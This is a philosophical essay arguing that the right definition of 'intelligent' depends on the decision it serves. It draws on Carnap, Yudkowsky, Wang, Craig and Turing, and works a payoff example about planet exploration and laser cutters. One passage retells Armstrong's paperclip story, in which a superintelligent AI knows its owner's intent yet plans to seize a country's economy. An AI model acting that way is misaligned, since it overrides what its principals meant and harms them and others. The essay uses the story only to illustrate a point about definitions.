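# Purpose-relative definitions of intelligence: why the right meaning of "intelligent" depends on the decision it serves

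## What is a purpose-relative definition of intelligence?

A purpose-relative definition of intelligence is one judged right or wrong by how well it answers the question it was made for. Someone who asks whether a machine, an animal or a child is intelligent usually wants to decide something, such as whether the machine can work alone or which class the child should join, and a meaning that suits one of these questions may not suit the other. This approach contrasts with the long search for a single definition that would suit everyone. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions, eighteen from reference works and groups of experts and the rest from individual psychologists and AI researchers. None had become standard, though Legg and Hutter thought they overlapped enough to make one general definition possible.

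Perhaps the plainest statement of the purpose-relative view comes from an online discussion that began in July 2013. The participants were arguing over which machines count as intelligent. One would not apply the word to IBM's Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, or to any chess program of the day. Another used "intelligence" to mean, roughly, the power to optimize across many domains. A commenter then wrote that the purpose of a definition decides whether it is correct, so people who argue over the proper meaning of "intelligent" should first work out what they need the meaning for. The commenter's examples were deciding whether an AI is intelligent enough to explore a planet on its own and deciding whether it is intelligent enough for people to trust with a laser cutter.

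It is easy to fill in why these might call for different definitions. A machine alone on a planet will meet things its builders never thought of, and what they want from it is resourcefulness; if it tries something odd and fails, they lose a machine. The workshop is familiar and the task narrow. There the owner mostly wants to know that the machine will never cut the wrong thing, a hand for instance, and a taste for odd experiments counts against it. (Other participants objected that both decisions concern safety, and that a calculator hardly ever errs without anyone calling it intelligent.)

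The discussion started from a story by Stuart Armstrong, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. The owner of a paperclip factory goes away and casually tells the foreman to improve efficiency. The foreman plans to seize the country and devote its whole economy to paperclips, apart from the arms factories he needs to invade the neighbours and take their iron mines. Armstrong concludes that the foreman is an idiot, or is wilfully acting like one, and is no threat, because a man who misreads a simple request so badly is unlikely to reason his way into power. If the owner gives the same careless instruction, as a program, to a superintelligent AI, it might produce the same plan for a different reason. The AI probably understands what the owner meant, but it acts on its program, which doesn't tell it to respect what the owner meant. The plan is therefore not evidence that the AI reasons badly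 or that the plan will fail.

Calling the foreman an "idiot" implies both that the owner should not leave him in charge and that the neighbours need not fear his invasion. One word can convey both because a person who wildly misunderstands instructions is generally a poor planner as well. The AI misunderstands instructions but plans well, so the owner should not leave it in charge and the neighbours should worry. Anyone who asks whether the AI is an idiot therefore has to say whether they want to know if it can be left in charge or if it threatens the neighbours.

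### Disguised queries

*Disguised Queries*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, develops the idea behind the commenter's remark more fully. It describes a factory where a new worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. Blue egg-shaped objects are called "bleggs" and red cubes are called "rubes". Bleggs are also furry, opaque and slightly flexible, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. When a purple egg comes down the belt, the senior sorter calls it a blegg without hesitation because it has all the other features of one. The worker learns why the objects are sorted only after asking many questions. Bleggs contain vanadium ore and rubes contain palladium, and industry uses both metals.

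One might say that "blegg" means "object containing vanadium", and that colour and fur were only ever clues. The clues are good but imperfect. About 98% of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium and the other 2% contain palladium, so the factory should expect about twenty with palladium in a batch of a thousand. The vanadium share is 95% among purple bleggs and 92% among hard ones.

Suppose the factory's scanner finds one of the twenty, an object that looks like a blegg in every respect but contains palladium. It belongs in the rube bin, whatever its other properties. But almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, almost no rubes do, and bleggs with palladium glow about as often as other bleggs. A worker who has to guess whether this object will glow should therefore treat it as a blegg. The two groupings do not conflict, because each is used to answer a different question. Yudkowsky concludes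 that "Is this object a blegg?" can stand in for different queries on different occasions, and that nobody would have a reason to care about the answer without some query behind it. A disguised query is a question of the form "is this an X?" that stands in for the question the asker needs answered.

The disguise is hard to recognize because the question still seems open after it has been answered. *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, a companion essay that another participant recommended in the 2013 discussion, describes how a person can know the object's colour, shape, texture, glow and metal content and still feel that there is a further question of whether it is a blegg. Similarly, astronomers know Pluto's orbit, shape and mass, but people still ask whether it is a planet.

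How often two queries get different answers depends on the things being asked about, not on the words we choose. In 98 of every 100 ordinary bleggs, the metal and the glow occur together, so the factory can use a single word without trouble. "Intelligent" works for the same reason wherever the abilities people care about occur together, but it starts to mislead where they don't, as in Armstrong's AI.

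### Reports, stipulations and working definitions

Taken as a claim about every definition, the commenter's remark is too strong. Definitions come in several kinds, and purpose bears on them differently.

Some report usage. A dictionary entry for "intelligent" is wrong if it misdescribes how speakers use the word, however convenient the misdescription might be for somebody. There is a thin sense in which even this is relative to a purpose, since accuracy is what a dictionary is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) makes the general point with a row of examples: a commission that defines a border may aim at precision, a supreme court that defines "citizen" at fairness, a lexicographer at accuracy, so the standards for judging definitions are liable to vary from case to case. But the lexicographer's purpose is the same for every word, and it gives no help to someone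 with a robot and a laser cutter. Yudkowsky has little patience with people who reach for the dictionary in such disputes, because the meaning of a word cannot change how alike two groups of things are. (Usage does matter when a statute or a contract contains the word, since a court must then find out what the drafters meant.)

A stipulative definition gives a term a meaning that need not match earlier usage. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", which an author may introduce to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can object that the definition is incorrect, though they may find it useless.

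The purpose-relative view concerns a third kind, the working definition, which proposes a sharper meaning for a word already in use. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, explains in *A General Theory of Intelligence Topics* that an author offers one partly to prevent misunderstanding and partly to indicate what the word *should* mean, regardless of how people currently use it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called making such definitions "explication". Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, retells Carnap's example of "fish", which once covered more or less everything that lives in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes mammals. The new concept matched ordinary speech less closely, but zoologists wanted a grouping about which they could state general truths.

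Carnap thought that, strictly speaking, an explication can't be right or wrong, only satisfactory or more satisfactory than another. The purpose-relative view uses "right" in this weaker sense when it calls a definition right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an author may offer an explication either as an outright improvement on a defective concept or as a "good thing to mean" by a term in a specific context for a particular purpose. Its example of the second is the logician's "if". In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so "if the moon is cheese, then snow is white" is true. This definition works very well for writing proofs, even though it poorly describes how people use "if" in conversation. The purpose-relative view likewise judges a definition of "intelligent" by how well it serves the user's purpose. Chen also uses Carnap's method, but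 hopes it will yield one definition for both humans and machines.

A working definition must meet other constraints besides serving its purpose. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, adapts four criteria from Carnap: the definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. Chen's example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres fails the first criterion. The definition is exact and simple, and a coach might find it useful, but it is unrelated to anything people have meant by the word. A purpose can only choose among definitions that are still recognisably about intelligence.

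### Three definitions in use

Three working definitions of intelligence come up often. Legg and Hutter prefer to define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Wang defines it as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, meaning that the system has to cope with too little knowledge, time or computing power. The third definition goes back to the psychologist Edwin Boring, who argued in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that intelligence, as something measurable, is what intelligence tests measure.

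The three definitions differ in substance. A program with complete knowledge of its tasks and ample computing power could achieve many goals without ever having to adapt in Wang's sense. A high test score doesn't require success in a wide range of environments, or any shortage of resources beyond the time limit. Wang writes in a technical report, also titled *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, that the existing working definitions are not equivalent and sometimes not even compatible, though each has its own theoretical and practical value.

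People who defend a particular definition of intelligence tend to appeal to what they want it for. Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to argue for one definition as objectively correct. In an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they recommend theirs partly because it captures what they hope to achieve in machines, a general and flexible capacity to succeed. Boring wanted to describe a pattern in test results, in which differences between people stay much the same from one test to the next and children who are still improving tend to keep their rank within a group. A definition by test score is at least a natural starting point for that. In *What is Intelligence?*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in June 2013, Luke Muehlhauser adopts the goal-achieving definition, corrected for the resources an agent uses, because people usually care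 about performance, such as whether an AI can replace human workers or improve itself without their help.

Muehlhauser also uses the self-driving car to show how much people can do with a vague term. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States with the computer in control for 98.2% of the trip. Engineers made progress without settling whether it counted as a self-driving car. A sponsor deciding whether to give computer vision more money could reasonably have said that it did. A passenger deciding whether to sleep on the back seat needed a stricter meaning, since a human had to take over for about one mile in every fifty-five.

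### Capability and trustworthiness

The passenger's question brings in trustworthiness, which the sponsor could largely ignore. Trustworthiness for a given job is capability together with reliability and acceptable aims. Capability is what a system can do when it tries, whatever its aims. Armstrong's AI is enormously capable but quite untrustworthy as a factory manager, while his foreman is neither very capable nor very trustworthy.

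Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that every agent succeeds only in some surroundings. A language model on a server in the desert with no power supply achieves nothing, and neither does a human at the bottom of the sea. So a statement about capability must specify a range of tasks and conditions. A statement about trustworthiness must also specify a job and give some idea of what would count as doing it badly.

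Most of the definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection concern capability. The psychologist Cyril Burt explicitly defined intelligence as "intellectual and not emotional or moral", and testers tried to exclude the effects of a child's zeal or industry. The commenter's laser cutter example supports a broader definition, because an owner about to hand over a dangerous tool wants to know about the recipient's aims and lapses as well as their skill.

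### The practical thesis and the broad thesis

The scope of the purpose-relative view depends on what counts as a purpose. Both of the commenter's examples are decisions about what to do with a machine. Yudkowsky's factory example is broader, because he treats both choosing a bin and guessing whether an object will glow as queries, even though the guess need not lead to any action. Wang's purpose is to give a field of research direction, and Boring's was to interpret a pattern in scores.

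On the strong reading, the *practical thesis*, only a practical decision can justify a definition of intelligence. If this is true, a biologist who defines the word to explain how crows solve puzzles has no justification for the definition until someone's choice depends on it. A defender could count the biologist's own choices, such as which experiment to run next, as practical decisions, but then nearly every inquiry would involve one and the thesis would exclude very little.

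The *broad thesis* is the weaker claim that a definition of intelligence must be justified by some purpose, including explanation or research. It is compatible with the biologist's approach and rules out only the idea that a definition could be right for no purpose. It also allows that a single definition might serve many purposes well. Chen, for example, wants a universal definition because it would help with decisions, scientific research and public understanding, and the broad thesis allows that kind of defence.

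## Why should a purpose decide which definition is right?

The case for purpose-relative definitions comes down to a short argument:

1. Whether something is intelligent matters only because the answer stands in for the answer to a further question.
2. A definition of "intelligent" is good when its verdicts answer that further question correctly.
3. Different further questions turn on different properties.
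4. So no single definition is best for all of them.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and some machine has one of the properties without the other. Suppose a machine is resourceful enough to explore a planet alone but too unpredictable for the laser cutter. Any definition that sorts machines into intelligent and unintelligent must put this machine in one group, which will mislead either the mission's planners or the workshop's owner. The argument's difficulties are in its premises, mostly the first.

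### Do people ever just want to know?

Much ordinary talk fits the first premise. Chen, Grimm and colleagues observe in *Machine understanding* that people use evidence about what machines understand to make claims about how safe and intelligent they are, so even people who ask "does it understand?" are often trying to answer another question. But someone who watches an octopus unscrew a jar may wonder out of curiosity whether it is intelligent, and the practical thesis fits this case as poorly as it fits the biologist with the crows.

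The broad thesis allows a better reply, because the curious person can usually say what they would like to find out. They may want to know whether the octopus worked out how to open the lid or got lucky, or whether it could open a different jar. A definition of "intelligent" can help or fail to help with these questions, even though neither is a decision, and the broad thesis requires only that.

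This reply risks making the thesis trivial. If every interest counts as a purpose, then so does wanting to know what intelligence really is, and the thesis amounts to saying that a definition should be good for whatever it is good for. One way to prevent this is to require people to state their purpose without using "intelligent" or a synonym. That rule allows "I want to predict which animals will solve unfamiliar problems" but excludes "I want to know which animals are truly intelligent," which gives nobody a way to tell a good definition from a bad one.

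With that requirement, the broad thesis does exclude the position of someone who grants that a rival definition explains, predicts and guides action at least as well as their own, but still insists that the rival is incorrect. It does not exclude the view that intelligence is a natural kind, a grouping that exists whatever our interests are and whose members share many properties for a common reason, as samples of gold do. If intelligence is like gold, most explanatory purposes will lead to the same definition, and the choice of purpose will matter much less than purpose-relativists tend to suppose.

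Some people also value intelligence for its own sake, as they value courage, and for them the "only" in the first premise is too strong. They still have to say what they admire, because a list of the quickest people they know will differ from a list of the most original.

### What counts as a fruitful concept

The second premise has a longer history. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap set out the four criteria that Wang later adapted. He weighted them unequally, allowing large departures from the old concept and putting simplicity last. Purpose enters through the criterion of fruitfulness, which he understood rather narrowly. He considered a concept fruitful if people can use it to state many empirical laws or, for a logical concept, many theorems.

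One of his examples is warmth. People first sorted things into warm and cold, then compared them as warmer and colder, and then physicists introduced temperature. A steel railing in winter feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, although a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Physicists use the thermometer reading because the laws of heat concern temperature, not how things feel. Someone choosing where to sit would do better with the older concept of warmth.

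Carnap had scientists in mind and took their purpose for granted. The philosopher Sally Haslanger made the choice of purpose explicit in *Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?* (2000). Haslanger's purpose was to resist oppression, and she proposed defining "woman", roughly, as someone whom society subordinates because it takes her body to be female. One consequence is that a female person whom nobody subordinates is not a woman in this sense. Haslanger accepted that. The definition is for finding and ending an injustice, and she hoped for a day when it would apply to no one. A clinic that invites women for cervical screening obviously needs a different definition. (The philosopher Jane Gatley has put Haslanger's question to the use of "intelligence" in schools.)

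Choosing a definition to suit a purpose is an example of what philosophers now call conceptual engineering, which Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, describes as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts. Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, say we can live with a defective concept, abandon it, improve it, or replace it for certain purposes in certain contexts. The purpose-relative view of intelligence mostly recommends the last option. Purposes can also conflict. Veit and Browning (2026), in *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*, distinguish naturalist from moral conceptual engineering and hold that the two are often at odds. For instance, a definition of intelligence that helps biologists compare crows with apes might be a bad guide to how we should treat either.

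### Why keep the word at all?

The owner of a laser cutter who wants to know whether a machine will hurt anyone could ask that without mentioning intelligence. The philosopher Maya Krishnan gave similar advice about "interpretability", a word for how easily people can understand a machine-learning model. As Grote and Huang (2026) explain in *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, the word was supposed to help developers choose between models, but it covers too many different things to be of much help. Krishnan would have developers name the property they need, such as whether the model shows how uncertain a prediction is. If the same is true of "intelligent", the argument that purpose should decide the definition looks more like a reason to drop the word than a guide to defining it.

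Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) suggests why people might keep such a word anyway. Craig starts from a need that any human community would have, rather than from how people use "know", and works out what concept would meet it. People need true beliefs about their surroundings, but they can't get all of them from their own eyes and ears. A man up a tree, for example, can see whether a tiger is coming when the people on the ground can't. So people need to pick out good informants, who are within reach, likely to be right about the question, and recognisable as likely to be right. Craig argues that a community with this need would come up with something very like our concept of knowledge.

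At first each inquirer cares only about who can tell *them*, now, about *this* tiger. But people also recommend informants to one another without knowing what the next inquirer will have at stake, so a label useful to everyone has to mean something like "reliable enough for almost anybody's purposes". Craig calls this change objectivisation. It explains how a word people invented for particular purposes could come to look as though it had none. It also gives a reason to keep the word, because people often have to pass on information before anyone knows which question it will help answer.

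Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, use this method to study understanding, a concept much closer to intelligence. They argue that people need to find robust competence, a stable and flexible ability to succeed at certain tasks in varied situations, in pilots, doctors and anyone they hope to learn from. Robust competence is hard to observe because a track record takes work to collect and comes mostly from routine conditions, and a competence that looks solid may fail in new ones. People therefore ask candidates to explain things, and treat a grasp of how the parts of a subject connect as a sign that the competence will survive a change of conditions. On this account, the concept of understanding is a stand-in for robust competence, but it remains distinct because it concerns how someone's mind is organised rather than what they succeed in doing.

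We can try the same exercise on intelligence by asking why a community that already had the word "understands" would invent "intelligent". Understanding is usually limited to a subject, so one villager understands boats and another understands fevers. Suppose the river changes course and the village must send somebody to find a new crossing. Nobody understands the new river, so the villagers want whoever is most likely to work it out. They also want to know which child to apprentice to the healer, before any of the children has treated a patient. A word for people who do well at things they have never done before would help with both choices. It would also help the villagers assess enemies they don't trust, since a raider who is good at working things out is a reason to post an extra sentry.

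In this story, "intelligent" stands for competence at new tasks, whichever side the competent person is on. That is fairly close to the ordinary meaning. But the story is guesswork, as such stories generally are. Craig's method identifies a plausible need but gives no historical evidence that the need produced the word. Someone else could start with a village that mainly needed fast arithmetic and arrive at a different definition.

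Stand-ins also complicate the second premise. A useful definition may pick out a property that is easy to detect instead of the one the asker cares about, provided the two tend to occur together. Whether they do depends on the population. Among people, the ability to explain something clearly is a decent sign of competence, though Queloz and Beckmann admit that some who understand a subject best lecture on it incomprehensibly. They expect an AI system trained only for accurate prediction to tend towards "opaque understanding", which has great predictive power but is too complicated for people to follow. An examiner who judges competence by clear explanations would underrate such a system.

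### Turing's replacement question

Alan Turing made the most famous attempt to redesign the concept of intelligence. He opened his 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?" and rejected answering it by studying how people use the words. If common usage settled the meaning, he argued, a Gallup poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. He asked instead whether a machine could pass for a human being in a game played through typed conversation.

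Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, reads Turing's substitution as partly replacing the notion of thinking with a sharper notion of intelligence. Turing conceded that opinions would differ about whether the substitution was appropriate, and so anticipated the complaint that a replacement changes the subject. P. F. Strawson later pressed this complaint against Carnap, and Queloz has answered it.

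Turing said he did not want to define thinking, though people often treat his imitation game as a definition of intelligence. According to Miłkowski, the game is an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a thought experiment that prompts intuitions in the reader. Descartes had held that no mechanism could use words as people do, and Wittgenstein thought the sentence "a machine thinks" somehow nonsensical. But a reader who can imagine a machine getting through an unrestricted conversation finds machine intelligence conceivable, whether or not anyone runs the test.

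The game suits that purpose well and others badly. Turing suggested in 1952 that the machine should have to fool a considerable proportion of a jury of non-experts. That criterion is precise enough for a thought experiment, but an engineer needs a more precise one. Miłkowski points out that nobody can really break the test into components and measure how well a model does, whereas machine translation researchers have at least rough automatic scores. He thinks this explains why the test stayed outside mainstream language technology.

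Turing's example is a problem for the practical thesis, because nobody in 1950 had a conversational machine to employ, license or switch off. His purpose was to show that a mechanism might think. If his replacement question was a good one, that theoretical purpose was enough to justify it.

### Different questions, different properties

Wang illustrates the third premise. Psychologists have mostly used "intelligence" to study differences between people, so their definitions can leave out whatever all people share, such as having to act with too little time and knowledge. AI researchers compare people with computers, and this shared condition may be the most important difference between the two. The same test score can therefore mean different things for a person and a computer. People have fairly similar innate abilities, so someone who solves more problems on an IQ test has probably learned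 better, and the test indirectly measures learning. But a programmer can build a system that does well on the test and can learn nothing else.

Even a question about understanding can split in this way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, replace the yes-or-no question with three kinds of understanding, each tied to a kind of internal mechanism:

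- *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of one thing. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it to ten times its normal maximum, the model declared that it was the bridge.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
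- *Principled understanding* captures a rule that unifies many facts. Some models memorise their training examples for a long time and then abruptly begin to handle new ones, usually while becoming simpler inside.

An archivist who wants a model to find every mention of a bridge needs it to have only conceptual understanding, while an accountant who wants correct sums for numbers the model has never seen needs it to have principled understanding. Beckmann and Queloz add that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside crude shortcuts in the same model, so the accountant can infer very little from the archivist's good experience about whether the sums will be right.

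Wang's own definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, shows what happens when someone applies Carnap's criteria to intelligence. For similarity, the definition must fit an ordinary human being without depending on human biology, and it must not fit a program that merely sorts lists. For exactness, it should avoid terms such as "mind" and "consciousness" unless its author defines them first. Wang takes fruitfulness differently from Carnap. A fruitful definition of AI gives researchers a goal and tells them which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to leave out. ("To fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both possible engineering goals, he notes, but different ones.)

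A definition that does well on one criterion often does worse on another. Wang compares choosing a definition to a weighted sum and says that researchers set the weights subjectively. He concludes that there is no correct working definition of AI, although some are better than others. He regards simulating a brain, passing for human and solving practical problems as different fields that share the name "AI" for historical reasons.

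Several 2020 commentaries dispute how Wang weighs his criteria for a definition. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) objects that Wang's definition fails Wang's own test of exactness, because readers need two and a half pages of explanation to know what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means. Stone, a computer scientist, accepts it as *a* definition of AI but not as *the* definition. He wants a "big tent" in which researchers work from many definitions, or from none, and he thinks governments should regulate AI sector by sector because it is not one thing. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly to match how people speak of animals and human experts.

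Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang has defined "intelligence" but not "artificial". Rapaport would define AI as the study of how much of cognition a computer can carry out. He also separates three goals of AI researchers: to extend what programmers can do by any means that work, to model human thinking, and to find out whether cognition in general is computable. A program that solves a problem in a way no human would could succeed at the first goal while being useless for the second.

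Stone and Wang disagree less about definitions than their tone suggests. Both accept that different research projects need different definitions. Wang worries that a shared name hides the differences, while Stone worries that a narrow definition will exclude good work from the field.

### Could one definition still serve everyone?

A purpose is still needed if a definition yields a profile, with separate scores for resourcefulness, reliability and so on, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The mission's planners and the workshop's owner could use the same profile, but they would look at different scores. Only their own purposes can determine which scores matter and how high they must be.

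A more serious reply is that having many definitions causes confusion. In some parts of machine learning, "robustness" means withstanding inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes, while in others it means coping with ordinary changes in the environment. Grote and Huang warn that researchers may then seem to contradict each other about a model when they are only using different definitions. A single definition that is second best for every question might be better overall than a set of tailored ones because it prevents such confusion. Craig's objectivised concept of knowledge is a compromise of this sort. The argument for purpose-relative definitions shows that no single definition is best for every question. Whether people should actually use several depends on how often the answers differ, how serious the mistakes are and how easily listeners can tell which meaning is intended.

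New words would reduce the confusion. The philosopher Ned Block did this with consciousness, separating out a narrower notion called "access consciousness". Chalmers, who discusses the example, says people often fight over the old word instead because words have power, and a familiar one already has a central place in how people explain things. "Intelligent" has that kind of power, since redefining it may affect which research gets money or which child gets a school place, and coining a new term usually won't.

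### The limits of measurement

People who know what they need a concept for may still be unable to use the definition that best fits that purpose. Grote and Huang argue that machine-learning researchers are unlikely to adopt a redesigned concept unless they can measure it or build it into a system.

Fairness is the clearest example. Ideally, we would check whether a model treats people fairly across every combination of sex, race and religion, as well as within each category, since a black woman may face disadvantages greater than the sum of those faced by black people and by women. But the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of categories. Ten yes-or-no categories give 1,024 groups, so a dataset of 10,000 people would average fewer than ten per group, too few for most statistical tests. Researchers can relax the tests for small groups, but that lowers the standard of fairness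 for people who are often already treated badly. They can also require only a minimum standard of treatment for everyone, which is easier to check but permits large inequalities above the minimum.

The owner of the laser cutter has a similar problem. Suppose they decide that a machine is intelligent enough to use the cutter if it causes an accident in fewer than one cut in 10,000. To be 95% confident of that, they would need to see about 30,000 cuts in a row without an accident, in conditions like those of the real workshop. Few owners can wait that long, so most will rely on a simulator or a shorter trial, and in practice a machine that passes will count as intelligent enough.

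Concepts that come with a test have an advantage, whether or not they are the best ones. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, and he published a set of puzzles to measure it. Grote and Huang credit the puzzles, which became the basis of a million-dollar prize, with spreading the idea. Chollet openly built them on knowledge that humans share. Grote and Huang doubt that anyone can avoid a human standpoint entirely, because people have to design the tests and interpret the results. A researcher could define intelligence for machines quite unlike us, but would still have to test the definition on tasks that people understand.

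## How does a decision pick out a definition?

Decision theory gives a way to measure how much better one definition of "intelligent" suits a decision than another. A definition sorts systems into classes, usually two. Suppose someone has to decide what to do with a machine and knows only which class it belongs to. They will choose whatever gives the best results on average for machines in that class. The definition's value for that decision is the average result they can expect before they learn which class their machine is in.

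The measure comes from work on the value of questions. In *Quality and Quantity of Information Exchange*, the linguist Robert van Rooy (2003) represents a question by its complete answers, which divide up the possibilities. He scores the question by how much the asker can expect to gain from hearing the answer before choosing what to do. A yes-or-no definition of intelligence lets someone ask such a question about a machine, namely whether it meets the definition.

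### Two decisions and four types of machine

Suppose, in the earlier planet and laser cutter examples, that every machine either explores well or doesn't, and either handles tools safely or doesn't, and that the four resulting types are equally common. When the mission's planners release a machine on the planet, they gain 10 if it explores well and lose 6 if it doesn't. When the workshop's owner lends a machine the laser cutter, the owner gains 4 if it handles tools safely and loses 40 if it doesn't. If the planners or the owner refuse, they gain and lose nothing.

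With no word for any of this, the planners release every machine. Half the time they gain 10 and half the time they lose 6, for an average gain of 2. The owner refuses every machine, because lending to all of them would lose 18 on average.

If "intelligent" means "explores well", the planners release the intelligent half and refuse the rest. They gain 10 half the time, so the definition is worth 5 to them. It is worth nothing to the owner, who still refuses everybody because half the good explorers are unsafe with tools, as are half the bad ones.

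If "intelligent" means "handles tools safely", the owner lends to half the machines and gains 4 each time, so the definition is worth 2 to the owner. It doesn't help the planners, because safe machines explore no better than unsafe ones. The planners release every machine and average 2, as they did without the word.

A compromise definition could require both abilities, but only a quarter of the machines would qualify. The planners gain 10 on each of those, an average of 2.5 across all the machines. They refuse the rest because only one in three of them explores well, so releasing them would lose a little on average. The owner gains 4 on each machine that qualifies, an average of 1 across all the machines.

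| What the word means | Worth on the planet | Worth in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| No word | 2 | 0 |
| Explores well | 5 | 0 |
| Handles tools safely | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2.5 | 1 |
| Two separate words | 5 | 2 |

The best definition for each decision is the one with the highest worth in its column. The compromise definition is not the best for either decision, nor is it the best single definition for any mixture of the two. "Explores well" has the highest average worth if more than 40% of the decisions concern the planet, and "handles tools safely" does if fewer do.

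People with two words, one for each ability, get 5 on the planet and 2 in the workshop, a total of 7. They could get the same 7 with one word if the two abilities always occurred together, because half the machines would then have both and half neither.

An overlap slightly short of this helps the planners but not the owner. Suppose that half the machines have each ability, and that 90% of the machines with one ability also have the other. An owner who knows only that a machine explores well still refuses to lend it, since lending would gain 4 nine times in ten and lose 40 the tenth time, an average loss of 0.4. The planners can do quite well knowing only whether a machine handles tools safely. Releasing a safe machine now gains them 8.4 on average, and half the machines are safe, so "handles tools safely" is worth 4.2 to them. It is worth 2 to the owner. Its total of 6.2 is higher than the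 5 for "explores well", although it had the lower total when the abilities were independent.

With these payoffs the order switches once the overlap passes 75%. Beyond that point, a single word for both jobs should follow the job where a mistake costs more. (How far the abilities of real systems overlap is a matter for evidence, and arithmetic can't settle it.)

### When is one definition better for every decision?

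Two separate words do at least as well in both columns as any single word. This follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s, and van Rooy states the relevant special case. One sorting *refines* another if each of its classes lies inside one of the other's classes. For example, sorting pets into spaniels, other dogs and cats refines sorting them into dogs and cats. A sorting that refines another is worth at least as much for every decision, whatever the payoffs. If neither refines the other, each is worth more than the other for some decision.

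Anyone who knows a thing's class in the finer sorting can work out its class in the coarser one, so they can always make the same choice they would have made with less information, and sometimes a better one. If a sorting does not refine its rival, at least one of its classes contains things that the rival separates. If there is a prize for naming a thing's class in the rival sorting, people who know that class win every time, while people who know only its class in the first sorting sometimes have to guess.

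One sorting into two classes can refine another only if both draw the same line. So for any two yes-or-no definitions of intelligence that draw different lines among the machines people might meet, the first is better for some decisions and the second for others. Van Rooy proves a similar result for people who assign no probabilities and judge each option by its worst outcome, so the point does not depend on calculating averages.

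Blackwell's theorem would hold for any word. Even a definition of "intelligent" based on 100-metre times beats its rivals for some decision, such as choosing a relay team. The theorem guarantees that a suitable decision is possible, but anyone using it to argue about intelligence must still show that people face that decision and would naturally describe it by asking who is intelligent.

The theorem that a finer sorting is never worse also leaves out the time it takes to give descriptions and the money it takes to run tests. These are why people use the word "intelligent" instead of describing every machine in full. Zack Davis, who extends Yudkowsky's account of categories in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, imagines an engineer at the blegg factory with a table of 128 combinations of colour, shape and metal. The engineer would find it unbearable to write a separate instruction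 for each. Grouping the objects as bleggs, rubes and a few oddities lets the engineer describe the same data with 57 numbers and send the other machines a one-word message.

A definition's worth is an average, so a definition can be worth having and still do harm in a particular case. Planners who define intelligence as both abilities get 2.5 instead of 2, but they refuse good explorers that are clumsy with tools. They would have gained 10 on each of those explorers by knowing nothing.

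The measure also assumes that nobody else reacts to the information. Van Rooy describes three people who can either take one euro each or agree unanimously to a gamble that pays two of them three euros and the third nothing. If nobody knows who will lose, they all agree, since each expects two euros on average. If someone announces the loser beforehand, that person refuses and everyone gets one euro. A label may therefore be worth less when everyone can see it than when only one person can.

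### What to predict, and what predicts it

Even if a decision selects the definition, people can't define intelligence however they like by choosing their purposes. Davis shows why with a small example.

Suppose someone has to guess a random whole number from 1 to 8, and the penalty is the square of the error. With no information, the best guess is 4.5 and the expected penalty is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even moves the best guess only to 4 or 5 and lowers the expected penalty to 5. Learning whether it is low (1 to 4) or high (5 to 8) moves the best guess to 2.5 or 6.5 and lowers the expected penalty to 1.25. Both hints eliminate half the numbers, but the odd-or-even hint is nearly useless for this purpose.

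A different purpose can reverse which hint is useful. A guesser who wants to know whether that many socks will make complete pairs should ask whether the number is odd or even, and would gain nothing from hearing that it is low. The guesser's values determine what they are trying to predict, but once they have chosen that, the numbers alone determine which hint predicts it.

Davis makes the same point about poison. A chemist with no interest in living things would have no reason to group cyanide with hemlock. People group them because they care about human health, and anyone who cared about dogs instead would add chocolate to the group. But caring about health doesn't affect which substances kill. Davis's earlier essay, *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, discusses the ancient sailors who counted dolphins as fish. Their grouping correctly predicted fins and a streamlined body. A sailor who used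 it to predict egg-laying would have been right about most fish but wrong about dolphins.

The planners are in the same position. They can decide that what they want from a machine is success on unfamiliar ground, but they can't decide that solving puzzles in a laboratory predicts it. Two planners who agree completely about the purpose may propose different definitions, and one of them may simply be mistaken. (Someone may also pick a definition because it will mislead others, which is a different fault.)

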